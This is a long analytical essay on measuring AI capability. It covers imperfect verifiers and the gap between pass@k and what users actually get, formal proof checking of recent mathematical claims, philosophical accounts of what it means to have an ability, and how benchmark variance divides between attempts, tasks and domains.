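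Tests also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 programming problems had official solutions that failed the official tests, often because the problem allowed several outputs and the tests accepted only one. When the user has only one attempt, these rejections can make using a verifier worse than not using one. In Iyengar's data, one attempt by a software agent fixed 32.5 percent of faults without a filter and 25.1 percent when a language model had to approve the repair first. How strict a verifier should be depends on how many attempts are available, and Iyengar's method estimates the right strictness from a small sample of tasks with known answers. On new tasks, the strictness it chose came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight.

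### Several verifiers at once

Checking each answer twice is the obvious way to reduce a false acceptance rate of 5 percent. If the two checks err independently, only 0.25 percent of wrong answers pass both, and the share of accepted answers that are right on the hard task rises from 17 to 80 percent. A third independent check raises it to 99 percent.

Language models used as judges don't err independently. Iyengar tested eight of them on 500 MATH problems and found that a third of all wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Using the majority vote of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, instead of a single call raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, and the final results hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same procedure improved results by up to 4.8 points.

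Saad-Falcon and colleagues got much better results from imperfect verifiers by weighting them unequally. Their system, Weaver, combines 33 judges and reward models. It estimates how much to trust each one mostly from the pattern of agreement among them, using known answers for only about 1 percent of the questions. They generated 100 answers per question with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and averaged the results over four benchmarks. The first answer was right 68.4 percent of the time. Majority voting reached 72.2 percent and Weaver 87.7 percent, while coverage was 91.9 percent. The generation-verification gap was therefore 19.7 points with voting and 4.2 with Weaver.

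This is the best evidence that crude selection partly caused the 2024 plateau. But three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, so the verifiers only have to tell a handful of options apart.

Weaver's combined scores also did badly in one of Iyengar's tests. On a larger set of GPQA questions, with answers from an older Llama model, the top-scoring answer was correct about 43 percent of the time, less often than the answer chosen by a single judge.

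### A theorem with one checked proof and one unchecked

A proof checker comes closest to a perfect verifier. The most widely used one in recent AI work is Lean, a programming language in which a proof is a program. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. The papers construct a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere if stretching and bending are allowed, but not if every change must also be smooth. They prove this in two ways, but the proof checker Lean has accepted only one of the proofs. The other uses "lasagna modules", a tool that mathematician Kim Morrison helped invent. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted by the result but noted that this second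 argument had no Lean proof, "so maybe it is nonsense!" The remark is partly a joke, but Morrison also set up a public project to formalize the argument and invited people to use their AI systems on it.

The check covers only the statement given to the proof checker. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while the papers also claim that there are infinitely many. Someone must also confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes this work for another result from the same month. The auditors ran the proof through three separate checkers, expanded the definitions to confirm that the theorem concerned the right kind of space, and removed one condition to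 confirm that the proof then failed.

Morrison gives no number of attempts for the Poincaré proof, but an earlier OpenAI release offers some idea of the scale of such work. In October 2026, the company published hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model that had tried about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. These figures count problems rather than attempts, though, and one run lasting hours may contain many abandoned ideas. A week before the release, a group of mathematicians had recommended in *Responsible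 Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that companies state how many problems of comparable difficulty their models tried and failed to solve.

That number matters for judging the model, as it does for any hand-picked demonstration, but it doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. When b is zero, every accepted answer is right, whether p is one in two or one in a million.

### What checking costs in different fields

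Programs are nearly as easy to check as formal proofs, since a set of tests often runs in seconds or minutes, but tests cover only the cases their writers thought of. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs that passed the tests were also worse than correct ones in ways the tests didn't measure, such as naming and comments.

In a laboratory, each check uses up materials and days of work, so a team may be able to test only five candidates out of a thousand. Measurements are also noisy. Scientists conventionally accept a 5 percent chance of a false positive, so the figures for the hard task above could also describe a search for a working drug among candidates of which one in a hundred works. Laboratories have one advantage over panels of AI judges when errors come from random noise, because repeating the experiment then gives a nearly independent check.

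The problem is worse in strategy. A company that chooses one of a hundred business plans learns how that plan turned out, perhaps years later, but never learns how the other ninety-nine would have done. A good plan can also fail through bad luck. Nobody can estimate a or b from such a record.

A reader can judge a page of prose in a minute, but readers disagree, and reading a thousand stories at ten minutes each would take one person about a month of full-time work. Brown and colleagues cite creative writing as needing more subjective comparisons than their pass-or-fail tasks.

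These differences make a system's usable abilities uneven even if its raw abilities are even. Suppose p is 0.1 on every task in five fields, so every field has the same pass@1 and the same pass@100. Iyengar measured the judge's rates below on MATH problems, and the other rates are invented for illustration.

| Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Attempts checked | Chosen answer is right |
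|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | 100% | 0% | 100 | over 99.9% |
| Software tests | 100% | 2% | 100 | 85% |
| Laboratory test | 100% | 5% | 5 | 37% |
| One AI judge | 93% | 51% | 100 | 17% |
| None | – | – | 1 | 10% |

Someone who used the system in all five fields would call it brilliant at proofs and hopeless at the last kind of work, although a single attempt is equally good in each. (The same quantities matter for whether an attacker can recognise a working result, and for how much of AI research can run as an automated search.)

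This unevenness comes from the checks, not the system, so a company can sometimes remove a gap between fields by writing better tests, without waiting for a better model. The gap still affects people who use the answers, though, and comparing pass@1 or pass@k would not show it.

### Models that check their own work

A stronger objection is that the gap is temporary, because models are learning to check answers as well as produce them. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had a model generate many answers and verify them itself, and found that performance kept improving as they scaled this up. The method lifted Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro above OpenAI's o1-Preview on reasoning tasks. Weaver's small remaining gap also supports the objection.

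A self-verification method did slightly worse than taking the first answer in tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, averaging 66.9 percent against 68.4 percent with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The models tested are far behind the best of late 2026, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well current systems judge. Shared errors may be a more lasting problem, because a model that finds a wrong argument convincing while writing it may well find it convincing again while checking it. Iyengar's results also suggest that better models make more convincing mistakes.

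If a model reviews and corrects its work before it answers, the correction is part of the attempt and raises p. Models will then have a higher pass@1 in fields where they can check themselves well, so the unevenness between fields will show up in pass@1 instead of in the gap between pass@k and what users get.

AI can also change how work is checked. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, September 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, a job that people had expected to take years. Proof checkers can increasingly verify mathematics that once needed expert referees. The same is possible for some software, where someone can state exactly what the program should do. It is hard to see an equivalent for a business plan or a short story, because it is difficult to say what counts as right.

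Researchers in the self-checking experiments could measure how often the verifiers were wrong only because the questions had known answers. In fields without an answer key, such as strategy or prose, a model may be getting better at judging work, but its users can't directly measure how often it accepts bad answers, so they can't tell how many attempts are worth making.

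## How often a system must succeed to count as able

Suppose a model proves a theorem in one attempt out of a thousand. The proof is as good as any other, but people may still disagree about whether the model can prove theorems of that kind. Philosophers have long had the same disagreement about whether doing something once shows that a person is able to do it and, if it doesn't, how often the person has to succeed.

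### Lucky throws

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) quotes an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, in which a hopeless darts player may "once in a lifetime, hit the bull." Kenny thinks this player lacks the ability to hit the bullseye. Whatever happens is possible, so if Kenny is right, an ability to do something is more than the possibility of doing it.

Another of Kenny's examples has a much higher success rate. Someone who draws from a shuffled pack without looking gets a red card half the time, but doesn't have the ability to produce one on request. Frequent success therefore isn't enough if blind guessing would do as well. A model that gets 50 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions right is in the same position.

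Hindsight also affects people's judgments. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, points out that once someone has surfed a wave, it is hard to deny that they were able to. Someone who says "I can surf that wave" beforehand seems to make the stronger claim that success is within their control.

Distinguishing general abilities from specific ones resolves part of the dispute. A trained tennis player without a racket has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability to serve right now. Mandelkern (2024) argues in *Chance, Ability, and Control* that trying to do something and succeeding proves a specific ability. Suppose Susie, a five-year-old, hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. On this view, if she hits it on a particular throw, she was able to hit it then, and before the throw there was a 0.1 percent chance that she would be able to. But Mandelkern expects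 everyone to agree that a single success doesn't prove a general ability.

People who test AI models mostly care about general abilities, because they want to predict how a model will do on the next task of the same kind, and one success is weak evidence for that prediction.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues the opposite in *Ability, control, and chance*, where he says that in one sense of "can", it is enough that success is possible. Usain Bolt could run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he needed very particular conditions and had little control over the exact time. Schwarz is less sure about a program that prints random symbols, which on this view can translate *War and Peace* into English because it might print the translation.

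Bolt's record doesn't look like a fluke because he also ran 9.63 and 9.69 seconds in Olympic finals, whereas the hopeless player's other darts presumably land all over the wall. Testers can look for the same difference in a model's failures. If most of the 999 failed proofs follow a sensible plan and fail at one step, the successful one resembles a record run. If they are nonsense, the model probably got lucky or had memorised the proof.

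### Ability as a rate of success

In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) argues that a person is able to do something if she succeeds in a large enough proportion of the relevant possible situations where she intends to do it. Jaster calls this proportion the *modal success rate*. The person's *track record* covers only the situations that actually occurred. It is evidence about the modal success rate, much as c successes in n attempts are evidence about p. But the modal success rate is usually broader than p, because the relevant situations can differ from one another, while p assumes one task under fixed conditions.

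Defining ability by the proportion of similar situations in which someone succeeds can account for both flukes and slips. A hopeless darts player who hits the target by luck still succeeds too rarely to count as able. A good golfer who misses an easy putt keeps the ability, because she would hole it in most situations like this one. Under an older theory, the *conditional analysis*, a person is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. The golfer is a problem for this theory because she tried and missed.

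The proportion of successes needed to count as able depends on context. Jaster compares "able" with "tall", where the conversation sets the height above which someone counts as tall. A very poor driver may truthfully say "I can drive" when a friend needs a car moved across an empty car park, but "I can't drive" when the car has to cross a crowded city.

Context also determines whether the best, worst or average performance counts. Jaster suggests that people sometimes compare two pianists by their best playing, and that an emergency doctor's worst results may matter most. For a hedge fund manager, the average usually matters. Ordinary talk about ability therefore already includes rough versions of peak performance, worst-case performance and the mean. Jaster also gives a toy formula that combines how often someone succeeds with how well:

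degree of ability = (weight₁ × reliability) + (weight₂ × achievement).

The weights depend on the context. For an archer, nearly all the weight goes on how often she hits the target.

### Harding and Sharadin's account

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt these ideas to AI. They begin with a naive test, in which someone asks a model one question under one set of conditions and decides from the answer whether it has the ability. They then refine the test step by step, using the example of an imaginary man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

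Kevin could get one vase right by guessing, so a fair test needs many vases. Harding and Sharadin make the same point about models with UNIFORM, an imaginary program that ignores its input and picks every token at random, with equal chances for all tokens in its vocabulary. UNIFORM might give any answer that a language model gives. If one possible success were enough, UNIFORM could do everything language models can do.

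They therefore require *reliability*, meaning success across a range of suitable questions rather than repeated success at one task, so hand-picked demonstrations are weaker evidence. But they note that for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, success in any situation may be a concern, so the required rate depends on the ability.

Kevin might also fail because he is distracted or the light is poor, without losing his skill. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability *competence* and what someone does on a particular occasion *performance*. A model's performance likewise depends on conditions such as the prompt and the sampling settings. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) describes an extreme gap between competence and performance. In 300 ordinary outputs, models never solved a problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything similar, but they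 produced such solutions when the researchers prompted for them directly.

With these two repairs, a model can do X if it reliably does X under at least one set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most AI researchers use roughly this definition.

A standard based on how often a system succeeds still counts some successes that happen for the wrong reason. Kevin, asked to identify forged vases, may have memorised the right answer for every vase in the test, or he may be picking out the most worn vases, which happen to be the forgeries. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer "What is 23 + 34?" correctly without adding anything. BERT, an early Google language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely through shortcuts such as answering yes when the sentences shared enough words. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on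 which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

Harding and Sharadin's final definition rules out such coincidences. A model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across questions when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. For short, they say that a model producing such output is "trying" to do X, without claiming that models have intentions.

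To check whether a model is trying to do a task, a tester can change the question. If the model is trying to add 23 and 34, for example, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but rewording "23 + 34" as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. The tester discards the outputs that fail this check and sees whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest in at least one set of conditions.

Discarding outputs can make a model look better than it is. *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* (Storrs-Fox 2023) criticises theories that count only the cases in which a person tries, because someone who sometimes gets distracted before trying has a less dependable ability. Suppose a model gives off-task outputs in half its runs and succeeds in 90 percent of the others. Its success rate is 90 percent if the off-task outputs are discarded, but its user gets a right answer 45 percent of the time. Harding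 and Sharadin accept that people often care how frequently a model tries, and recommend reporting that figure as well.

### Four test cases

Suppose UNIFORM has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, unlimited tries and a perfect verifier. Together, UNIFORM and the verifier will eventually solve any task whose solution can be written in those tokens. They also pass the check for trying, because the accepted answer changes from 57 to 58 when the sum changes from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, and stays the same when the question is reworded. If the verifier counts as another background condition, UNIFORM seems able to do every such task after all.

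The natural reply is that UNIFORM never tries, because its output is random whatever the question and only the verifier makes the accepted answer fit. But this exposes a gap in the definition. On a common reading in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a model that never tries would count as able to do anything. Jaster's theory avoids this by requiring at least one relevant situation in which the agent intends to act. Harding and Sharadin's testing procedure avoids it in practice, because it would have no outputs left to judge.

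Limiting the number of tries also resolves most of the puzzle. UNIFORM needs an average of 100,000 tries to hit a particular one-token answer, which a computer can do quickly. For a particular 20-token answer, it needs an average of 10^100. A machine making a billion billion tries every second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10^36. With any realistic number of tries, UNIFORM and its verifier can therefore find almost no answers except very short ones.

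A model that proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts has a low success rate, but for a long proof that rate is enormously higher than UNIFORM's, so the model must be contributing something. Still, if the other 999 attempts were real tries and the model does no better on similar theorems, it doesn't reliably succeed when it tries, so it lacks the ability under those conditions.

With 5,000 attempts and a proof checker, however, the chance of at least one proof is 99.3 percent. Harding and Sharadin count the sampling procedure as a background condition, and their definition doesn't clearly exclude a procedure that makes 5,000 attempts and keeps a proof that passes. But they also suggest that very complex software around a model creates a new model. The definition alone doesn't settle whether this procedure is a background condition or part of a new model.

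The 99.3 percent figure also depends on knowing p. If a tester's only evidence is one success in 1,000 attempts, p could be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. At the low end, 5,000 attempts would produce a proof only 12 percent of the time.

Almost anyone would say that a model that gets 99 in 100 easy sums right can add. Heering, in *Failure and Success in Agency*, argues that people can exercise an ability and still fail, as when they misremember a line of a poem, and a wrong sum could be the same kind of slip. But if the model has a 99 percent chance of getting each sum right, its chance of getting 100 in a row right is only 37 percent. If instead it always fails on a particular one percent of sums, perhaps those with many carried digits, it lacks a narrower ability, and its average score doesn't show this.

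Suppose a model always answers the original question correctly and always fails when someone rewords it. Its pass^k on the original is 100 percent for every k, so repeating that question will never reveal the problem. The model fails Harding and Sharadin's check for trying, because a change that shouldn't matter changes the answer. But they also treat wording as a background condition, and their definition requires success only in *some* conditions. The model may therefore lack the ability, or it may just need a particular prompt, as Kevin needs good light.

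A further test can separate these possibilities by keeping the wording that works and changing the numbers. If the model gets the new sums right, it can add but depends on one phrasing; if it gets them wrong, it has probably memorised an answer. Memorised answers may still be enough for a customer service system in which users choose from a fixed menu of questions. Harding and Sharadin would say that such a model has the ability in that deployment but not in general.

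Real models have shown milder versions of this weakness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple code. It succeeded 51 percent of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. Later reasoning models do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects them.

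In *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, Kikkert distinguishes between control, which separates ability from luck, and the availability of an action across varied circumstances. Testing a model repeatedly on one task helps rule out luck, but showing how widely it succeeds requires varying the questions and their wording.

### A threshold, a degree or a whole system

The way people plan to use a model often determines how reliable it must be. This addresses the usual complaint that thresholds are arbitrary because nothing special happens to a model between 89 and 91 percent. Suppose a user accepts one unchecked answer that has probability p of being right, and gains G if it is right or loses L if it is wrong. Using the model is worthwhile on average if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that p must be above L / (G + L). If the loss from a wrong answer is nine times the gain from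 a right one, the threshold is 90 percent.

With a perfect verifier, the user can discard wrong answers and pays only for the attempts. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the user will spend c/p on average to get a right answer. If a right answer is worth G, trying is worthwhile when p is above c/G. For a proof worth $10,000 and attempts at $1 each, the system must succeed more than once in 10,000 attempts on average.

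A model that proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts easily succeeds often enough to count as able, while one that gets 99 sums in 100 right may not. If a payroll error costs 200 times what a correct sum earns, the model must be right about 99.5 percent of the time to break even. Such thresholds aren't arbitrary, but they reflect the use as much as the model, so the same model can count as able for one job and not for another.

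Another option is to report degrees of ability instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, defines a capability as the probability of success on a task under stated conditions. It measures that probability with no help, with correct answers to the preliminary steps, and with wrong ones. A model that does well only with correct preliminary answers has a different weakness from one that fails even with them, and a single verdict would hide the difference.

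Someone who reports ability as a matter of degree can also give the whole curve of scores as k rises, instead of choosing one value of k. The peak and reliable scores are closely linked. For example, pass@2 always equals (2 × pass@1) − pass^2. People can therefore agree on all the scores and still disagree about which one matters for their purpose.

On this view, UNIFORM has a tiny degree of ability at everything. This seems harmless, because a success probability of 10^-100 fairly describes a useless system. A bigger problem is that a model that has memorised a set of sums may have the same curve as one that can add. A tester needs new questions to tell them apart, however detailed the scores are.

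A third position attributes the ability to the whole system, including the sampler and any verifier. Harding and Sharadin instead identify a language model with the function that scores possible next tokens, and treat the sampler as part of the conditions. They admit that this choice is largely a convention. But there is no answer to mark right or wrong until a decoder picks tokens, so even p is a property of the model and sampler together.

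van Duijn and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once the software around them added steps for reasoning and checking. People likewise rely on notebooks and calculators, and an employer seldom asks what an accountant could do without them.

Replacing or removing parts of a system can reveal what each contributes, which crediting only the whole system can hide. If the theorem-proving model is replaced with UNIFORM and the proof checker is kept, the system no longer produces proofs. Removing the checker instead leaves the user with a thousand attempts and no quick way to find the correct one.

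People can also remove parts of a system. Harding and Sharadin imagine a company that puts a perfect filter around a model, stopping every harmful output from reaching users. The filtered product can't do the harmful thing, but the model still can, and would do it for anyone who obtained it without the filter, so a report on the product alone would leave out this capability.

Of the three, treating ability as a matter of degree is the best starting point, provided that the report describes the whole system and the conditions. A threshold can then be set for each use, ideally before anyone sees the results.

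### Slips by people and by machines

When an accountant gets one sum wrong, people don't usually conclude that the accountant can't add. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should also separate performance from competence. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* explains that a difference in scores may come from how researchers gave the task to the people and the machines.

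Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance unevenly. When judging people, researchers accept that someone can do well without competence, as when a student cheats, or badly despite it, as when a student panics. When judging language models, they mostly look for the equivalent of cheating and treat failures as proof that the ability is missing.

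One example is a study in which people beat language models on the grammar of sentences nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. In another example, a small experimental model chose the wrong word to complete a sentence when it had only a few steps of internal computation, and the right word when it had more.

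It is reasonable to judge people and models somewhat differently. A person who gets 99 unfamiliar sums right has almost certainly learned to add, since few people could memorise that many answers. A model's training data may have included the same sums, so its successes need more checking, but this doesn't justify treating each failure as a lack of ability.

Excuses for failure need checking too, because otherwise any mistake could be excused. A model that starts each attempt afresh can't make mistakes from tiredness, as a person can, so random sampling is a more plausible cause. Suppose a model gets 99 sums in 100 right. If it makes no mistakes when the decoder always picks the most likely token, then random sampling caused the errors, and the model is more competent than its score suggested. If the errors remain, the tester has to look for another cause, such as the wording of the questions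 or a limit on the length of the answer. Until someone removes the cause, the model will still make about ten mistakes in a payroll with 1,000 sums.

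## How much unevenness comes from variation between attempts

A system that is equally good at two fields can still pass a task in one and fail a task in the other, and a user who sees this may conclude that it is better at the first. If the success probability p is 0.7 on both tasks, the system will pass exactly one of them 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). With one task from each of five fields and the same p, the user will see a mixture of passes and failures 83 percent of the time.

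Luck also hides real differences. If p is 0.9 on one task and 0.5 on the other, a single attempt at each will show the right order only 45 percent of the time. The two results will match half the time, and in the remaining 5 percent the system will pass the task it is worse at and fail the other.

### Errors in a domain's score

Averaging over many tasks removes most of this luck. Suppose a domain has 100 tasks, p is 0.5 on each, and a tester runs each task once. The score's *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, is the square root of 0.25/100, or 5 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between two such domains is about 7 points. Two domains with the same true score would therefore show a gap of 10 points or more about one time in six.

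These errors can raise or lower a domain's average score, but if the tester repeated the whole exercise many times, the scores would average out to the domain's true pass@1. Variation between attempts therefore can't explain a gap that remains after many attempts.

Variation between attempts can make a profile look more uneven than it is, because people notice the best and worst domains, and the gap between those is biased upward even when each domain's score is unbiased. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each task in five domains of 100 tasks each, the highest and lowest scores in a single run will differ by about 11 points on average. With twenty such domains, the average gap is about 17 points.

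In 60,000 attempts at 500 software repair tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues found run-to-run differences of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The largest was for Devstral-2, a coding model whose scores ranged from 60.6 to 66.6 percent at temperature zero. The researchers warn that an apparent improvement from 31 to 33 percent could easily be noise if each score comes from a single run.

One recommendation is to work out in advance how many runs a comparison needs. If an agent's score typically varies by 1.5 points from run to run, a tester comparing two such agents needs about nine runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 2-point difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Scores in a domain with 100 tasks instead of 500 would vary a little over twice as much from run to run, so comparisons between small domains need even more runs.

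Rerunning the same tasks measures only the error that comes from variation between attempts. Another tester who wrote 500 new tasks of the same kind would get a different score, partly because some of the new tasks would be easier or harder than the old ones. More attempts at the old tasks would not reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks.

### Splitting the variance

The two sources can be separated exactly. Score each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and let m be the average success rate over all the tasks. *Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. A pass lies 1 − m from the mean and a failure lies m from it, so the variance of a single outcome is

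m(1 − m)² + (1 − m)m² = m(1 − m).

By the same reasoning, repeated outcomes on one task have a variance of p(1 − p). The average of this quantity over all tasks is the attempt variance:

mean of p(1 − p) = m − mean of p².

Task variance is the variance of p itself from task to task:

variance of p = mean of p² − m².

Adding attempt variance and task variance cancels the mean of p² and leaves m − m², or m(1 − m), so the two account for all the variation. In the earlier example of two domains with the same average, the variation is all attempt variance in the domain where p is 0.5 on every task, and all task variance in the domain where p is 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest.

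The mean of p² is the pass^2 score, so attempt variance equals pass@1 minus pass^2, and two attempts per task are enough to estimate the split. Two attempts at a task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so attempt variance is half the share of tasks on which they disagree. Suppose a system passes 60 percent of its attempts overall, and its two attempts disagree on 48 tasks out of 200. The attempt variance is half of 0.24, or 0.12. The total variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, so half the variation comes from differences between attempts at the same task.

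Task variance divides in the same way, into the variance of p around its domain's average and the variance of the domain averages. If a system averages 80 percent in one domain and 40 percent in another of the same size, each average lies 0.2 from the overall mean, so the variance between domains is 0.2², or 0.04.

The run-to-run figures from Bjarnason and colleagues give a rough first estimate. If the chance of success, p, had been the same on all 500 tasks, scores would typically have varied by about 2.1 points between runs. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, varied by 1.5 points with one scaffold, and Devstral-2 varied by 1.1 points with another scaffold at its recommended temperature. Dividing each of these figures by 2.1 and squaring the result gives the share of total variance that comes from variation between attempts, which is about half for DeepSWE-preview and a quarter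 for Devstral-2. Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, so the true shares could be quite different.

### Five kinds of office work

Thinkingbox-Bench, the set of 507 business tasks from Li and colleagues, allows a better estimate because each model made 20 attempts at each task. It has about 100 tasks in each of five domains: online retail, travel booking, car insurance, internal IT support at a bank, and IT and personnel support at a consulting firm. An agent talks to a simulated user, looks up records and changes them. It passes only if the database ends in the right state, with no missing or extra changes. A few tasks also check what the agent tells the user.

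Li and colleagues don't publish the split itself, but it follows from the average scores and standard errors that they give for each domain. Squaring a domain's standard error and multiplying by its number of tasks gives V, the variance of the measured success rates. With 20 attempts per task, these rates still contain some luck, so V equals the task variance plus a twentieth of the attempt variance. The full attempt variance plus the task variance is m(1 − m). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

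attempt variance = (20/19) × (m(1 − m) − V).

Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, for example, averaged 49.95 percent on the 104 booking tasks, with a standard error of 4.38 points. V is therefore 0.0438² × 104, or about 0.200, while m(1 − m) is 0.250. The attempt variance is 0.053 and the task variance is 0.197.

The shares below come from repeating the calculation for each domain, weighting the results by number of tasks, and adding the variance of the five domain averages. They are rounded and depend slightly on the method. For example, using the standard error for the whole benchmark instead changes them by at most about one percentage point.

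| Model | pass@1 | Between attempts | Between tasks within a domain | Between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 18% | 78% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 43% | 55% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 15% | 83% | 3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 52% | 40% | 8% |

How much of the variation is luck therefore depends heavily on the model. More than four fifths of it persists when Opus 5 and Astra repeat the same task, while about half disappears for Kimi-K3. Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but differences between attempts make up more than twice as large a share of the variance for GPT-5.4.

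Counting the tasks with mixed results supports these estimates, since it puts the four models in the same order as the shares do. Opus 5 passed 241 tasks on all 20 attempts, failed 106 on all 20, and had mixed results on the other 160. Astra had mixed results on 129 tasks, GPT-5.4 on 334 and Kimi-K3 on 408.

Some of the attempt variance comes from the test setup rather than the models. As in τ-bench, the simulated user's wording varies from one attempt to the next, and technical errors count as failures. Both raise the share in the "Between attempts" column.

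### What one result predicts

The split also shows how much a user can learn from one attempt. If a system passes a randomly chosen task, its chance of passing that task again is the mean of p² divided by m, which is 94 percent for Opus 5. If it fails, its chance of passing on the next attempt is the attempt variance divided by 1 − m, which is 12 percent for Opus 5.

A result says much less about the rest of the domain. These are the chances of success on the next attempt, calculated from the same published figures:

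| Model | Same task, after a pass | Same task, after a failure | Another task in the domain, after a pass | Another task in the domain, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 12% | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 28% | 66% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 8% | 59% | 57% |
| Kimi-K3 | 78% | 30% | 61% | 53% |

If a user sees Opus 5 pass one task and fail another, repeating both tasks will give the same pattern 83 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for Kimi-K3. The original pattern is therefore a fairly reliable guide to how Opus 5 will do on those two tasks again, but little better than a guess for Kimi-K3. It doesn't justify much of a conclusion about two whole domains for either model. A user who sees Opus 5 pass one retail task, for example, has learned almost nothing about how well it handles retail tasks in general.

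### Gaps between domains

Differences between domains make up only 4 percent of the variation for Opus 5, even though it averaged 80.7 percent in retail and 50.0 percent in booking. The 4 percent is a share of the variation in single outcomes, which vary a lot because each is either 0 or 1. A domain average combines about a hundred tasks, which cancels most of the luck in single attempts but preserves the difference between domains.

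The gap between retail and booking is 30.8 points, more than five times its standard error of about 5.7. Most of that error comes from the choice of tasks. If someone reran the same tasks 20 times each, chance variation between attempts would typically move the gap by only 0.6 points. With one run of each task, it would typically move the gap by less than 3 points.

The same calculation can be made for the whole profile. In one run of all 507 tasks, variance between attempts would produce about 3 percent of the variance among the five domain scores for Opus 5, 5 percent for Kimi-K3, and 13 percent for GPT-5.4, whose domain averages are closer together. Variation between attempts therefore explains little of the measured unevenness between domains on a benchmark of this size. Its share would be far larger on a benchmark with five tasks per domain.

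But a stable gap may exist because one set of tasks is harder, not because the model is jagged. Booking tasks take an average of 8.8 actions, against 4.4 in retail, and their policy is 3,684 words long, against 945. Across the 14 models that Li and colleagues tested without training them further, scores averaged 19 points higher in retail than in booking. A good part of Opus 5's gap probably reflects that difference in difficulty.

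Comparing models on the same tasks partly controls for differences in task difficulty. Opus 5 scored 3 to 12 points higher than GPT-5.4 in four of the five domains, but 18 points lower in booking. Harder tasks alone would not reverse the order of two models. The 18-point gap is about three times its standard error if the errors in the two scores are unrelated, and probably more because both models faced the same tasks. This reversal is better evidence of jaggedness than the 31-point gap within one model.

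The same caution applies to the 78 percent of Opus 5's variation that lies between tasks in the same domain. This figure is an upper limit on stable jaggedness within domains because it also includes ordinary differences in difficulty. In retail, for example, some tasks need one action and others need ten.

### Easy questions that models sometimes miss

Difficulty matters less when every question is easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

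Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family contains one original question, called a seed, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes a family under family pass@4 if it answers at least one of the four questions correctly, while family pass^4 requires it to answer all four correctly.

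Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single attempt, and all had a family pass@4 of 100 percent. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Faisal writes that the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time", but that figure is the share of families with at least one failure, and the top five models got 2 to 4 percent of single answers wrong.

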